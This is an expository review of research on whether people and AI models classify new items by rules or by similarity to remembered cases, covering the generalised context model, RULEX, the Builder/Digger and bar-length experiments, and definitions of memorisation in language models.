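# Rules and remembered cases in people and AI models, and whether evaluations can tell which one drives a decision

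## Two ways of deciding, and why a test score does not separate them

Categorisation means sorting items into classes, as when a doctor calls a rash eczema or a spam filter calls a message junk. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people sort an unfamiliar item. A person may apply a rule, such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", or may recall earlier dogs and compare the new animal with them. Experiments support both accounts, and Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, report that people use rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered cases when items are distinct. A similar question arises for AI models, which learn from very large collections of examples. A model's correct answer may come from the general pattern in those examples or from a few that resemble the question. It is hard to find out whether distinctness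 matters for models as it does for people, because the two ways of deciding often produce the same answers.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses objects that have a colour and a shape. Each has one of two invented names, "dax" or "fep", and colour alone determines which. Suppose two learners study three of these objects and then see a fourth.

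| Object | Seen in training? | Correct name | Learner with the rule "green is dax" | Learner that counts features shared with remembered objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | yes | dax | dax | dax |
| Purple circle | yes | fep | fep | fep |
| Purple diamond | yes | fep | fep | fep |
| Green circle | no | dax | dax | undecided |

Both learners score 100% on the training objects, but they treat the green circle differently. The rule learner has seen diamonds called both dax and fep, so it concludes that shape is irrelevant and classifies the circle by colour. The other learner finds that the circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so it has no reason to prefer either name.

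A test on new objects does not always separate the two learners. If the purple circle had been missing from training, neither learner would have seen any circle. The green diamond would then have been the closest match to the green circle, and both learners would have answered "dax".

A rule-based decision depends only on the few features that define the category. An exemplar is a particular past case stored in memory with its category. An exemplar-based decision depends on overall similarity to stored exemplars, counting all or most of their features. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum based on how many features a learner uses.

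### The generalised context model

The best-known mathematical account of exemplar-based decisions is the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. In an example from *The generalized context model* (2012), a person's category of birds is just their memories of the sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches they have come across. Navarro (2006), in *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process*, describes the steps that lead from such memories to an answer.

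The model places every item at a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The distance between a new item i and a stored item j is

d(i,j) = [ Σₖ (wₖ · |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|)ʳ ]^(1/r)

where xᵢₖ is the value of item i on feature k, and wₖ is the share of attention that the learner gives to that feature. With r = 1 the differences simply add up. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

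s(i,j) = exp(−c · d(i,j))

Identical items have a similarity of 1. The sensitivity c sets how steeply similarity drops: at a high c only near-duplicates of the new item count for much, and at a low c even remote cases have a say. Finally, the probability of choosing category A is the summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by the summed similarity to all stored items:

P(A | i) = Σ_(j in A) s(i,j) / Σ_(all j) s(i,j)

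For the green circle, suppose a mismatch on a feature scores 1 and a match scores 0, each feature gets an attention weight of 0.5, and c is 2. The green diamond and the purple circle are each at distance 0.5, which gives each a similarity of 0.37. The purple diamond is at distance 1, with a similarity of 0.14. The probability of "dax" is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.37 + 0.14), or about 42%. Counting shared features gave a tie, but here the purple diamond makes "fep" slightly more likely than "dax".

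Attention can change this result. If the learner attends only to colour, the green diamond becomes a perfect match and the probability of "dax" rises to 79%, or above 99% at c = 6. The answers of an exemplar learner that attends only to the defining feature are then almost impossible to tell from a rule user's. The model is flexible by design because similarity varies with context. For example, people find a human and a mannequin alike in appearance but quite unlike in vitality.

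Later versions of the model add another parameter, γ, and raise each summed similarity to that power before comparing them. With γ = 3, the 42% above becomes 28%, because a higher γ widens any lead a category has. Navarro shows that this procedure is equivalent to a learner who retrieves cases from memory one at a time, similar ones more often, and stops when one category is γ cases ahead. Under Navarro's assumptions, γ = 1 corresponds to tolerating a 25% error rate, and γ = 3 to tolerating about 4%. The same stored cases can therefore produce variable or nearly deterministic answers, so nearly deterministic answers are not evidence of a rule.

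### Boundaries, and rules with exceptions

Decision-boundary models use the same kind of space but need no stored cases. The learner draws a line through the space and assigns everything on one side to category A and everything on the other to category B. For a rule about a single feature, the line is at a right angle to that feature's axis. Suppose the items are circles of different sizes, each with a radial line at some angle. One such rule is "an angle of level 2 or more means A", which gives the same answer for large and small circles. Past cases close to the new item make no difference. Answers can still vary near the line, because the learner's perception and placement of the line are both noisy. A gradual change in the answers is therefore compatible with a strict rule.

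Many categories have no simple rule that works for every member. In the RULEX ("rule plus exception") model, people adopt an imperfect rule anyway and memorise the cases that break it. *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998) illustrates this with a standard set of nine training items, five in category A and four in B. Each item has four features, each with the value 1 or 2. A learner might adopt the rule "1 on the first feature means A, 2 means B", which fails for two items, 2111 in A and 1122 in B. The learner then stores two fragments, "2, anything, 1, 1 is A" and "1, anything, 2, 2 is B", and gets all nine items right without storing any item in full. Another learner might base the rule on the third feature and store two different exceptions.

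These two learners give the same answer on all 16 possible items. Both answer A exactly when at least two of the first, third and fourth features have the value 1. They have learned different rules and different exceptions, but no one could tell them apart by testing their answers, or tell either of them from a third person who had learned only the rule "at least two of three".

RULEX fits people's average answers in this task about as well as the exemplar-based context model does, so averages alone do not distinguish the two models. Researchers can distinguish them by looking at each person's whole pattern of answers to the seven new items and counting how often each pattern occurs. RULEX predicts that distribution reasonably well, and the context model predicts it badly. This is good evidence that many people in the task used idiosyncratic rules, though Nosofsky and Palmeri do not regard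 RULEX as sufficient by itself and aim for a hybrid with exemplar memory. Their version for continuous features is already partly such a hybrid, because it uses similarity to decide whether a new item should be treated like a stored exception. If a circle of 5 mm with its line at 46° is a stored exception, a new circle of 5.1 mm with its line at 46.3° will probably be treated the same way.

### Agreeing and conflicting items

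Researchers can build items on which the two kinds of learner must give different answers. A transfer item is one absent from training that shows how a learner generalises. It is an agreeing item if the closest training case has the category that the rule gives for the new item, and a conflicting item if that case has the opposite category.

The classic materials come from a task that Allen and Brooks introduced in 1991, with drawings of imaginary animals. An animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body, spots) and otherwise a Digger. Neck and tail length are irrelevant. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, print the full list of items, in which each of eight transfer animals is the twin of one training animal and differs from it only in its spots. Two of the pairs look like this:

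| Animal | Legs | Body | Spots | Neck | Tail | Category by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training animal | six | round | no | short | long | Digger |
| Its twin, a conflicting item | six | round | yes | short | long | Builder |
| Training animal | two | round | yes | long | long | Digger |
| Its twin, an agreeing item | two | round | no | long | long | Digger |

A correct answer to the agreeing item is uninformative, since the rule and the remembered twin both lead to "Digger". On the conflicting item the rule leads to "Builder" and the twin to "Digger". Applying the generalised context model to the eight training animals, with equal attention to all five features and γ left at 1, gives the following chances that a pure exemplar learner will produce the rule's answer:

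| Sensitivity c | Agreeing item | Conflicting item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 52% |
| 5 | 76% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 27% |

The learner in the bottom row would score rather well on a test made up of items like the agreeing one. The gap between the columns indicates exemplar use, and it grows with the sensitivity, c. When c is low, each new animal resembles all the stored ones to some degree, so its twin has little more influence on the decision than the others.

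The comparison is fair only if both kinds of item are equally hard for someone who follows the rule. Thibaut and Gelaes argue that the agreeing items in the earlier experiments were easier. The agreeing item in the table has all three Digger features, so any two checks settle it, and animals this clear-cut were always agreeing items. Also, a person who checks legs, then body, then spots can stop after two checks on every agreeing item but needs all three on every conflicting one. Slower or less accurate answers to conflicting items could therefore come from following the rule. Thibaut and Gelaes's first experiment controlled for both problems and showed no difference between the two kinds of item. Their second, in which the new animals looked more like their twins, did show a difference.

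### Three things called memorisation

Machine learning researchers usually discuss stored cases under the term "memorisation", which they use for at least three things.

One kind of memorisation is repeating training text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several versions of this for large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. For example, a passage is "discoverably memorised" if the model, given its beginning, continues it exactly as in the training text. But a model can also continue a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens (words or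 pieces of words). The model reproduced them exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictability.

Another sense is counterfactual: the model's output changes if one case is removed from the training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition that Zhang and colleagues gave in 2023. For a training example x,

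mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where the averages run over random subsets of the training data and over the randomness of training. A large difference means that the model does well on x because it saw x.

The remaining sense is generalisation by similarity to stored cases, which the generalised context model describes. This sense concerns new items, whereas the formula above measures how a case affects the model's handling of that same case.

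Researchers can extend the idea of removal to new items, which makes it a natural test for exemplar use, but the two senses still do not coincide, because a rule-based decision can also depend on a single training case. Removing the purple circle from the three training objects raises the exemplar learner's probability of calling the green circle a dax from 42% to 73%, while the rule learner's answer stays the same. Removing the purple diamond instead deprives the rule learner of the only object that showed shape to be irrelevant. "Circles are feps" then fits the data as well as "green is dax" does, and the rule learner may well switch.

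The relevant sense for a comparison with people is generalisation by similarity to stored cases, because the human experiments test new items. Word-for-word recall matters only as a sign that a case is available to use. The word "memorisation" on its own is best kept for a slightly wider meaning, that a model's output depends on particular training cases beyond what the general pattern in the data would give.

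### Whether rules and similarity differ at all

All of this assumes that rules and similarity are different things, which is less obvious than it looks. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) begin by arguing that each can be expressed in terms of the other. A procedure for computing similarity is itself a kind of rule. Conversely, for any rule, one can define a similarity measure that counts two items as alike only when the rule gives the same output for both. Classifying items by that measure gives exactly the same results as the rule.

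That construction is artificial, but the Builder rule is a realistic example of the same problem. A person could apply it by checking for at least two of three features, or by comparing each case with an ideal Builder that has all three and requiring at least two matches. Both methods give the same answers, as does a one-layer neural network with a threshold.

Hahn and Chater's way out is to ask how the learner matches a new item to what it has stored. Their criterion has two parts:

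- In rule use the match is strict, so that the item either satisfies the condition or does not. In similarity-based processing the match is partial and comes in degrees.
- A rule is more abstract than the item it applies to: "barks and is furry" leaves out that this animal is also large and brown. A remembered case is as specific as the new item.

The same knowledge can serve as a rule or as a basis for judging by similarity, depending on how the learner uses it. A learner can apply "Monkeys like bananas" as a rule to a newly met monkey, or use it to guess that gorillas also like bananas because they resemble monkeys. The two parts of the criterion can also combine to describe other processes. Strict matching to a fully specific case is a memory bank, which cannot generalise, and partial matching to an abstraction is one form of prototype theory.

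The criterion settles the Builder example in principle, because the three mechanisms match different things in different ways. But it requires the learner to actually consult a stored representation of the rule or case, not just behave as if it did. Planets, for example, move in accordance with Newton's laws without consulting them. Hahn and Chater conclude that standard neural networks trained by back-propagation (the usual method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors) are neither rule-based nor similarity-based, since they keep no past inputs and do not match new ones against anything.

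On that reading, such a network does not decide by exemplars, and no experiment is needed to show it. The definitions that Dasgupta and colleagues use are more practical for AI models because they concern which features and cases the output depends on, which researchers can measure from outside. But these definitions support weaker conclusions, since a network that fails on conflicting items behaves like an exemplar learner but may not store any exemplars.

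Hahn and Chater also review the experimental tests psychologists have relied on and find none decisive alone. Errors on conflicting items count against the particular rule the experimenter had in mind, but a prototype or a simple network could also produce them. Correct extrapolation far beyond the training range is strong evidence against similarity to past cases, but a one-layer network can also do this without a rule. They put more trust in agreement among several kinds of evidence and in comparisons of fully specified models. They add that processes that give identical answers can still differ in how they learn, how they cope with noise, and how easily new information changes them.

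## Experiments on people that vary how distinct the items are

The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Roger Ratcliff developed their view of distinctness in *Comparing categorization models* (2004) and in a 2006 review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*. The results they reviewed did not consistently favour either exemplar-based or rule-based theories.

They use learning to explain why people use rules for confusable items and exemplars for distinct ones. They distinguish simple items, such as lines of various lengths, from complex ones, such as words and objects. People begin with a rule, but may gradually learn features that tell the items apart. After that, people can store items as exemplars and classify new ones without the rule. Lines differ in little besides length, so there may be no further features to learn. Sheep differ in more ways. Someone new to a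 farm might separate two breeds by the colour of their faces, but a year later may know many of the sheep individually and classify a new one by its likeness to them. On this account, how distinct items are depends partly on the learner's experience with them.

Other researchers' experiments are relevant to both halves of the claim. Some use distinctive drawings for which people already have a perfect rule, and others use bars that differ only in length.

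### A perfect rule in full view

The Builder and Digger task is a demanding test of whether people use exemplars, because they don't need exemplars to do it. When Thibaut and Gelaes ran it, the rule stayed in view on a sheet of paper throughout. In the basic version, students sorted eight training animals five times each with feedback, then eight new animals without feedback.

Lee Brooks and colleagues, who devised the task, found that people did worse on conflicting items, and that this effect depended on how the animals were drawn. Regehr and Brooks (1993) used individuated features, meaning that each animal has its own version of a feature, so one animal's six legs do not look like another's. People did worse on conflicting items than on agreeing ones only when these features formed a distinctive whole animal. Allen and Brooks had also found no difference when they replaced the drawings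 with written lists of features, which all look much alike.

Later studies found the same pattern. When the drawings were highly distinctive, error rates were 20 to 40 percentage points or more higher on conflicting items than on agreeing ones. Lacroix, Giguère and Larochelle (2005) used interchangeable features, so every round body looked the same. In one of their experiments, people had error rates of 7% on conflicting items and 3% on the training animals those items resembled. Hahn and colleagues (2010) found an effect of around 5 points with simple figures and a rule about a single feature. But the studies also differed in the amount of practice and in the rules people used, and a one-feature rule is easier to apply than a two-out-of-three rule. The contrast between 40 points and 5 therefore does not measure the effect of distinctness alone.

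Two of Thibaut and Gelaes's experiments allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same training animals. In the experiment that showed no reliable effect, each new animal differed from its training twin in its spots. Among animals that needed the same number of checks, students made errors on 10% of conflicting items and 6% of agreeing ones. In the next experiment, the new animal had an angular body where its twin had a round one, or the reverse. This change was subtler, since ten other people, who saw both kinds of altered animal for 0.3 seconds, picked the one with the altered body as the closer match 76% of the time.

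With these closer twins, 20 students misclassified 45% of the conflicting items and 3% of the agreeing ones. Their correct answers were also slower on conflicting items, at about 2.3 seconds compared with 1.6 on agreeing ones. These figures come from only two conflicting and two agreeing animals per person, but the error rates are almost the same when all eight new animals are included, at 43% and 3%.

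The stored cases were equally distinct from one another in both experiments, but how closely the new animal matched one of them, its twin, differed. Both factors matter in the generalised context model, which compares the new animal's similarity to its twin with its similarity to all the other stored cases. For example, a new animal with two legs, an angular body, spots, a long neck and a long tail is a Builder by the rule, but its round-bodied twin is a Digger. With c = 10 and equal attention to all features, a pure exemplar learner calls the new animal a Builder 51% of the time. If the change in body shape counts only a quarter as much as any other change, the figure falls to 21%. If the training animals were harder to tell apart, the twin would have less influence because the other cases would count for more.

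Regehr and Brooks thought the effect required the animal to form a distinctive whole. To test this, Thibaut and Gelaes cut the drawings into parts and scattered them over the screen in positions that changed every time. The 47 students still made more errors on conflicting items (32%) than on agreeing ones (17%). With the irrelevant parts removed, the error rates no longer differed reliably, but correct answers to conflicting items were still about 0.3 seconds slower. The same reduced set of features produced no effect when assembled into whole animals.

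Thibaut and Gelaes conclude that a past case influences the decision when whole animals or individual parts match very closely in appearance. This condition is narrower than distinctness in general. It also means the same person, with the same memories, may be swayed by a past case on one test item and not on the next.

Similarity affects people even when they apply a rule correctly. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes experiments by Hahn and colleagues in which a figure belonged to the category if it had three particular shapes in three particular places. People read this rule, saw 12 examples three times each, and then judged 96 new figures. Half of the new figures resembled the examples in features that the rule did not mention. This resemblance was equally common among members and non-members, so anyone going by similarity alone would have scored 50%. People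 erred only 5% to 9% of the time, but they accepted members faster when those members resembled the examples.

The effect persisted when people received feedback after every answer. Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce this with a computer model that chooses on each trial between applying the rule and retrieving an example. When the model used only the rule, it made about two errors and was 5 milliseconds faster on similar figures. When it used only retrieval, it was 199 milliseconds faster on them but got about half of the answers wrong. With feedback, the model learned to avoid retrieval and its similarity effect shrank, but people's did not. Resemblance to past cases seems to influence people whether or not it helps them, which suggests a mixture of the two processes more than a clean switch between them.

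### Bars that differ only in length

Rouder and Ratcliff give lines of various lengths as an example of simple items, so on their account people should sort them by a rule. The obvious rule is a length cutoff, with shorter lines in category A and longer ones in B.

It is hard to show that someone uses a cutoff. *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993) tested categories whose members followed a bell curve and whose best boundary was a straight line. A boundary model and an exemplar model described people's answers about equally well. Both models predict divided answers where the categories meet and more consistent answers further away. Where the categories meet, noise in a cutoff user's judgments has much the same effect as an exemplar learner's mix of remembered cases from both categories.

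In *Decision Boundaries in One-Dimensional Categorization*, Kalish and Kruschke (1997) avoided this problem by changing how they assigned the labels. Forty-two students saw blue bars one at a time, sorted each into A or B, and then learned the correct answer. Bars of 20 to 40 pixels were always A, and bars longer than 80 pixels were always B. In between, a bar of any length was A 60% of the time and B 40%. The best policy is to answer A up to 80 pixels and B above that, because A is the more likely answer for every length below the cutoff.

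Someone using a cutoff should switch from answering nearly all A to nearly all B in a single step as bar length changes. An exemplar learner can show two steps with a plateau between them, because about 60% of the remembered bars near a 60-pixel bar are A. The table gives the chance of answering "A" at five lengths. The values in the exemplar columns come from applying the generalised context model to one block of training bars, with distance measured in pixels.

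| Bar length (pixels) | Share of A in training | Exact cutoff at 80 | Exemplars, c = 0.2 | Exemplars, c = 0.02 | Exemplars, c = 0.02 and γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | 100% | 61% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 55% | 86% |
| 70 | 60% | 100% | 58% | 51% | 61% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 38% | 1% |

The plateau appears only if the learner distinguishes well between different lengths. At c = 0.2, a remembered bar that differs from the new one by 10 pixels counts 14% as much as an exact match. At c = 0.02, it counts 82% as much, and the plateau becomes a gentle slope. Raising γ, which exaggerates whatever lead a category has, makes that slope steep enough to look like a slightly unsteady cutoff. Since c should be low when items are easily confused, exemplar learners and rule users are hardest to tell apart on the items for which Rouder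 and Ratcliff expect rules.

Kalish and Kruschke analysed each student's last block of training separately. A two-step curve best described the answers of 18 students. A single step was enough for another 23, but their answers changed too gradually for a steady cutoff. One student's answers were too erratic for either curve. If the 23 single-step students did use a cutoff, it must have varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 28 pixels, depending on the student, although the region of overlap was only 40 pixels wide. Kalish and Kruschke find this implausible, since even a 5-pixel difference is easy to see. No student used the best cutoff. ALCOVE, an exemplar model built as a small neural network with one unit for each possible bar length, fitted all 42 students' answers.

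People might have kept moving their cutoff in response to the feedback, which would also make the curve shallow. In a second experiment, Kalish and Kruschke therefore tested 47 people without feedback after training them. They also widened the overlap and made A twice as common as B within it, to encourage people to use a cutoff. Six people now had steep curves and seemed to have picked a cutoff, though not the best one. A two-step curve again best described 18 people. ALCOVE fitted all but two people.

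These results are strong evidence against a single steady cutoff in most of the participants, but weaker evidence against rules in general. A person could follow a rule with two boundaries, calling short bars A, long bars B and anything in between "usually A", and this would produce a plateau without the person remembering any bars. Kalish and Kruschke accept that a two-boundary model could fit such answers. They also told participants that perfect accuracy was impossible, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Doing so would have lowered their accuracy only slightly, since in the first experiment the best cutoff gives 78% correct answers and matching the 60:40 split gives 73%.

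ALCOVE's success also does not show that people remembered individual bars. Kalish and Kruschke report fitted parameters for four people, including one of the six who seemed to have picked a cutoff. For this person the model's sensitivity, c, was 0.002, so a bar 50 pixels longer or shorter counted for about 90% as much as an exact match. A high scaling parameter then turned tiny differences into nearly all-or-none answers, so the exemplar model behaved like a cutoff. For a participant in the first experiment whose answers showed a clear plateau, c was 0.067 and a bar 50 pixels longer or shorter counted for less than 4%, which does look like memory for particular lengths.

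Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, argue that similarity to exemplars can also explain a wide variety of results that others had attributed to rules. But Kalish and Kruschke suspect that some of their participants were looking for a cutoff while others judged by similarity, and they suggest that a complete model may need both.

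### How general the effect is

The experiments with drawings of animals show that distinctness matters within one family of tasks. When the drawings have individual features and a new animal closely matches one of them, people make errors by putting it in the remembered animal's category, even with a perfect rule in front of them. When the features are interchangeable, these errors mostly disappear.

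But in those experiments, the experimenter gave people the rule on a sheet of paper. If the remembered cases have little influence, people use that rule, so the low error rates do not show that confusable items make people look for one. In the bar experiments nobody supplied a rule, and most people did not settle on a single cutoff. Both sets of results fit a more modest claim, that distinctness affects how strongly a particular past case influences a decision, and that what people do without that influence depends on whether they have a usable rule. Rouder and Ratcliff's evidence suggests that people sometimes, but not necessarily always, find such a rule for confusable items.

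It is also unclear how easily people confused the bars, because Kalish and Kruschke assumed that people perceived the lengths without error and did not measure how often they mistook one bar for another. A defender of Rouder and Ratcliff could therefore say that the bars were distinct enough to remember, at least roughly. Without a measure of confusability, anyone can explain exemplar use this way after the fact. To settle this, an experiment would have to measure confusability separately, for example by asking people to identify individual items, and then vary it while keeping the rule, the number of cases and the amount of practice the same.

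## Experiments on people that vary practice and the number of cases

If Rouder and Ratcliff are right in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, people should start with a rule and rely more on exemplars as they get to know the items. Practice should then change how people decide even when the items stay the same. The number of cases may matter too, since eight animals are easier to remember individually than twenty.

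### From one feature to several

Johansen and Palmeri looked for such a change in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002). They tracked how each person classified new items over the course of training. Early in training, people generalised from a single informative feature, as they would with a simple rule. Later, they attended to several features, and their answers were consistent with classifying items by their similarity to exemplars. Formal comparisons of rule, prototype and exemplar models supported this description.

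Conaway and Kurtz (2014) list this work among studies of the nine-item task that Nosofsky and Palmeri used to illustrate RULEX. In that task, even the best single-feature rule fails for two items, so people may have moved away from the rule because it was imperfect rather than because of practice itself.

Johansen and Palmeri regard their results as strong evidence that people change which information they use, but they are much more cautious about inferring a change in what people store. This caution makes sense because, as Nosofsky and Johansen argue, a learner could store exemplars from the start, attend almost entirely to one feature at first, and then spread attention to the others. Such a learner would seem to switch from a rule to exemplars without ever having used a rule.

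Nosofsky and Johansen fitted the generalised context model to earlier data from this task, and the best fit had c = 8.648 and γ = 1.702. With those values, the model predicts that a learner who gives 95% of their attention to the first feature will answer "A" to the new item 1222, for example, 90% of the time, in line with the rule "1 on the first feature means A". For a learner who has the same nine stored items but divides attention equally among the four features, the prediction is 31%.

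This argument also weakens the evidence for RULEX. The original comparison allowed RULEX learners to differ from one another but gave every exemplar learner the same attention weights. Nosofsky and Johansen instead assumed five groups of exemplar learners. Four each attended mainly to a different feature, and the fifth divided its attention in the best way for the task. This version explained 88% of the variance in how often each pattern of answers occurred among 227 people. The good fit is not very surprising, because the model has seven adjustable parameters. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single system based on exemplars may be enough, but they do not claim that their model is better than the alternatives.

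That view has more trouble explaining what people do near an exception to a rule. Suppose bars longer than 50 mm belong to category B, except for one 80 mm bar that belongs to A, and the longest of the other training bars is 70 mm. A new 90 mm bar is closest to the exception, so someone judging by similarity would tend to put it in A, while someone following the rule would put it in B. Erickson and Kruschke tested people on categories with a rule and exceptions in 1998 and 2002, and found that people extended the rule even to new items that most resembled a known exception.

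Rodrigues and Murre (2007) tried to explain this with exemplars alone by giving each exemplar its own sensitivity or its own attention weights. In the bar example, similarity to the exception could fall off so steeply that the exception hardly affects how the 90 mm bar is classified. But the other stored bars are further from the 90 mm bar, so the evidence for both categories may be close to zero. The model then gives rule-like answers only if its choice formula responds to tiny differences between these two values.

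In *Rule-based extrapolation*, Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008) ran a new experiment and again found that people extended the rule. Rodrigues and Murre's model could not account for the data, and a hybrid model with both rules and exemplars fit the data better. Another exemplar model might still succeed, but each new parameter makes it harder to test the claim that people use only exemplars.

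### Practice with a perfect rule

Nosofsky and Johansen limit their argument to tasks in which people work out the categories for themselves. They do not doubt that people can apply a rule when told to. Much of this dispute therefore does not apply to the Builder and Digger task, in which the rule stays in view throughout.

Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) gave 190 undergraduates the task to test the effect of practice. Practice could make the rule automatic and teach people to ignore irrelevant features, or it could strengthen their memory of each animal.

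Participants trained on either 8 or 20 animals, for a total of either 40 or 240 trials. They then classified eight new animals without feedback, four agreeing items and four conflicting ones. For some participants, each new animal differed from its training twin in its spots. For the others, it differed in its body shape, the subtler change that Thibaut and Gelaes had used. Seven of the eight groups had 24 people, and one had 22. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

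| Training | Spots changed: agreeing | Spots changed: conflicting | Body changed: agreeing | Body changed: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 animals, 5 times each | 98% | 82% | 97% | 53% |
| 8 animals, 30 times each | 90% | 70% | 92% | 40% |
| 20 animals, 2 times each | 95% | 91% | 97% | 75% |
| 20 animals, 12 times each | 94% | 85% | 94% | 58% |

(The published table has an error rate of 1% where this one implies 10%, for agreeing items in the second row. Only 10% fits the standard deviation printed beside it and the average gap given in the text.)

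Similarity had the clearest effect. The average gap between agreeing and conflicting items was 12 percentage points when the spots had changed and 38 when the body had. Both groups had received the same training, so the difference must have arisen when they saw the new animals, not when they stored the old ones. The comparison is weakened because the researchers tested the two groups at different times and did not assign people to them at random.

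In all four comparisons, people who had applied the correct rule 240 times did worse on conflicting items than people who had applied it 40 times, although errors on the training animals fell with practice. Not all of these differences are statistically reliable on their own. But when the researchers compared each conflicting animal with its training twin, the extra errors on the conflicting animal were reliably greater after 30 repetitions of the eight training animals than after 5.

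The effect of the number of animals is harder to isolate because, when the total number of trials is fixed, people who train on fewer animals also see each one more often. The group that saw 20 animals 12 times each had more repetition per animal than the group that saw 8 animals 5 times each, yet its gap was somewhat smaller (9 points versus 16 with changed spots, and 36 versus 44 with changed bodies). This suggests that the number of animals has a separate effect, but the researchers do not report a reliable difference between these two groups.

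Another problem is that, for every new animal with a changed body, the set of 20 included a training animal with the same five feature values, and therefore in the same category. The drawings were different, but an exemplar learner who noticed the match would have had a reason to answer correctly. For the new animal with two legs, an angular body, spots, a long neck and a long tail, storing all 20 animals instead of eight raises a pure exemplar learner's chance of giving the rule's answer from 51% to 88% (again with c = 10 and equal attention). Fewer errors after training on 20 animals therefore need not mean that people relied less on memory. But the overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was still smaller with 20 animals when the spots had changed, and only one of the eight new animals then had such a match.

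Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy suggest that people store a case more distinctly when they see few cases and see each one often. That would connect these results to the effect of distinctness, but the researchers did not measure how well people remembered individual animals. All the drawings were distinctive, and the researchers say they do not know whether the results would hold for less distinctive categories, such as squirrels or mobile phones.

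### Both at once

The group that saw 20 animals twice each, and then new ones with changed bodies, scored 97% on agreeing items and 75% on conflicting ones. Remembered animals must have lowered the second score, since nothing else about the conflicting items made them so much harder. But people must also have been using the rule, because always copying the category of the closest remembered animal would have got every conflicting item wrong, and guessing would have got only half of them right.

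Most people in this group seem to have followed the rule on some conflicting items and the remembered twin on others. If three quarters had always followed the rule and one quarter had always copied the twin, the average would have been similar, but the standard deviation of people's error rates would have been about 43 percentage points. It was 21, roughly what one would expect if each person had a one-in-four chance of error on each of the four conflicting items. Most people in two of the other groups tested with changed bodies also seem to have mixed the two strategies. The standard deviations in those groups were 24 and 29 points, and would have been about 49 if each person had used only one strategy. The group that saw eight animals five times each was more divided, with a standard deviation of 38 points.

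People sometimes went against the rule more often than they followed it. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy report a 60% error rate on the conflicting items for people who had seen eight animals 30 times each and were tested with changed bodies, although they also write that no group made errors on more than half of these items.

The researchers also looked for the influence of both the rule and remembered cases within a single decision. Sixty-eight people made no errors on conflicting items, so they had presumably followed the rule. They still took 1.69 seconds on those items, compared with 1.42 on agreeing ones, as if remembering the twin had interfered with applying the rule. Another 38 people got every agreeing item right and made one error on the conflicting items, while only ten showed the reverse pattern. If these errors had been random slips, the two patterns should have been about equally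 common.

Some of this slowing may come from the rule itself, since conflicting items could need an extra check when the spots had changed. The researchers gave different participants different versions of the rule, but this does not remove the problem. Comparing each new animal with its training twin removes it, because the twin has the same legs and body and so needs the same number of checks. In that comparison, exemplars reliably affected both errors and response times only when the body had changed. The response times of the 68 accurate people, who came from both conditions, are therefore suggestive at best.

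People did not consistently shift from rules to exemplars. Exemplars already had an effect after 40 trials, and people still used the rule after 240. Practice did seem to make memory faster than the rule for familiar animals. In the group that saw eight animals 30 times each and was tested with changed spots, people took about 0.6 seconds to classify the old animals and 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to classify new ones. Someone who applied the rule to every animal should have taken about as long on both.

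These results are compatible with Johansen and Palmeri's. Johansen and Palmeri's participants had to find rules for themselves, but the students with the Builder rule already had one that always worked, so they had no reason to give it up.

### Differences between people

People may also differ in whether they favour rules or remembered cases. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave 96 online participants five tasks that can distinguish rule users from exemplar users, and three tests of working memory. In one of the five tasks, people learned to sort invented words into animals, which ended in "k", and plants, which ended in "t". The new word "lonsint" was a conflicting item because the rule made it a plant, but it was very similar to "lonsink", a remembered animal.

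The other tasks varied widely:

- In a shape task, the category depended on whether two shapes matched in form or colour.
- In a function-learning task, people predicted one quantity from another. The true relation was V-shaped, and the test included values outside the training range. Rule users extended a pattern beyond that range, while exemplar users kept their predictions close to those they had seen.
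- A patterning task concerned foods and allergic reactions. If two foods each caused a reaction alone, they caused none together, and the reverse.
- In a picture task, people matched objects in two scenes either by appearance or by role, such as the person giving food.

People who used a rule in one task were somewhat more likely to use one in others. The patterning task fitted poorly with the rest, so the researchers dropped it and analysed the remaining seven measures. One "strategy" component explained 25.6% of the variance, and a working-memory component explained another 28.3%. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03). Three of the seven measures were memory tests, so the strategy component accounts for about 45% of the variance in the four strategy tasks.

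This tendency is moderate, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.40 between pairs of the four tasks. The task still matters a great deal. In the shape task, 36 of 82 people counted as rule users, compared with 20 of 80 in the word task.

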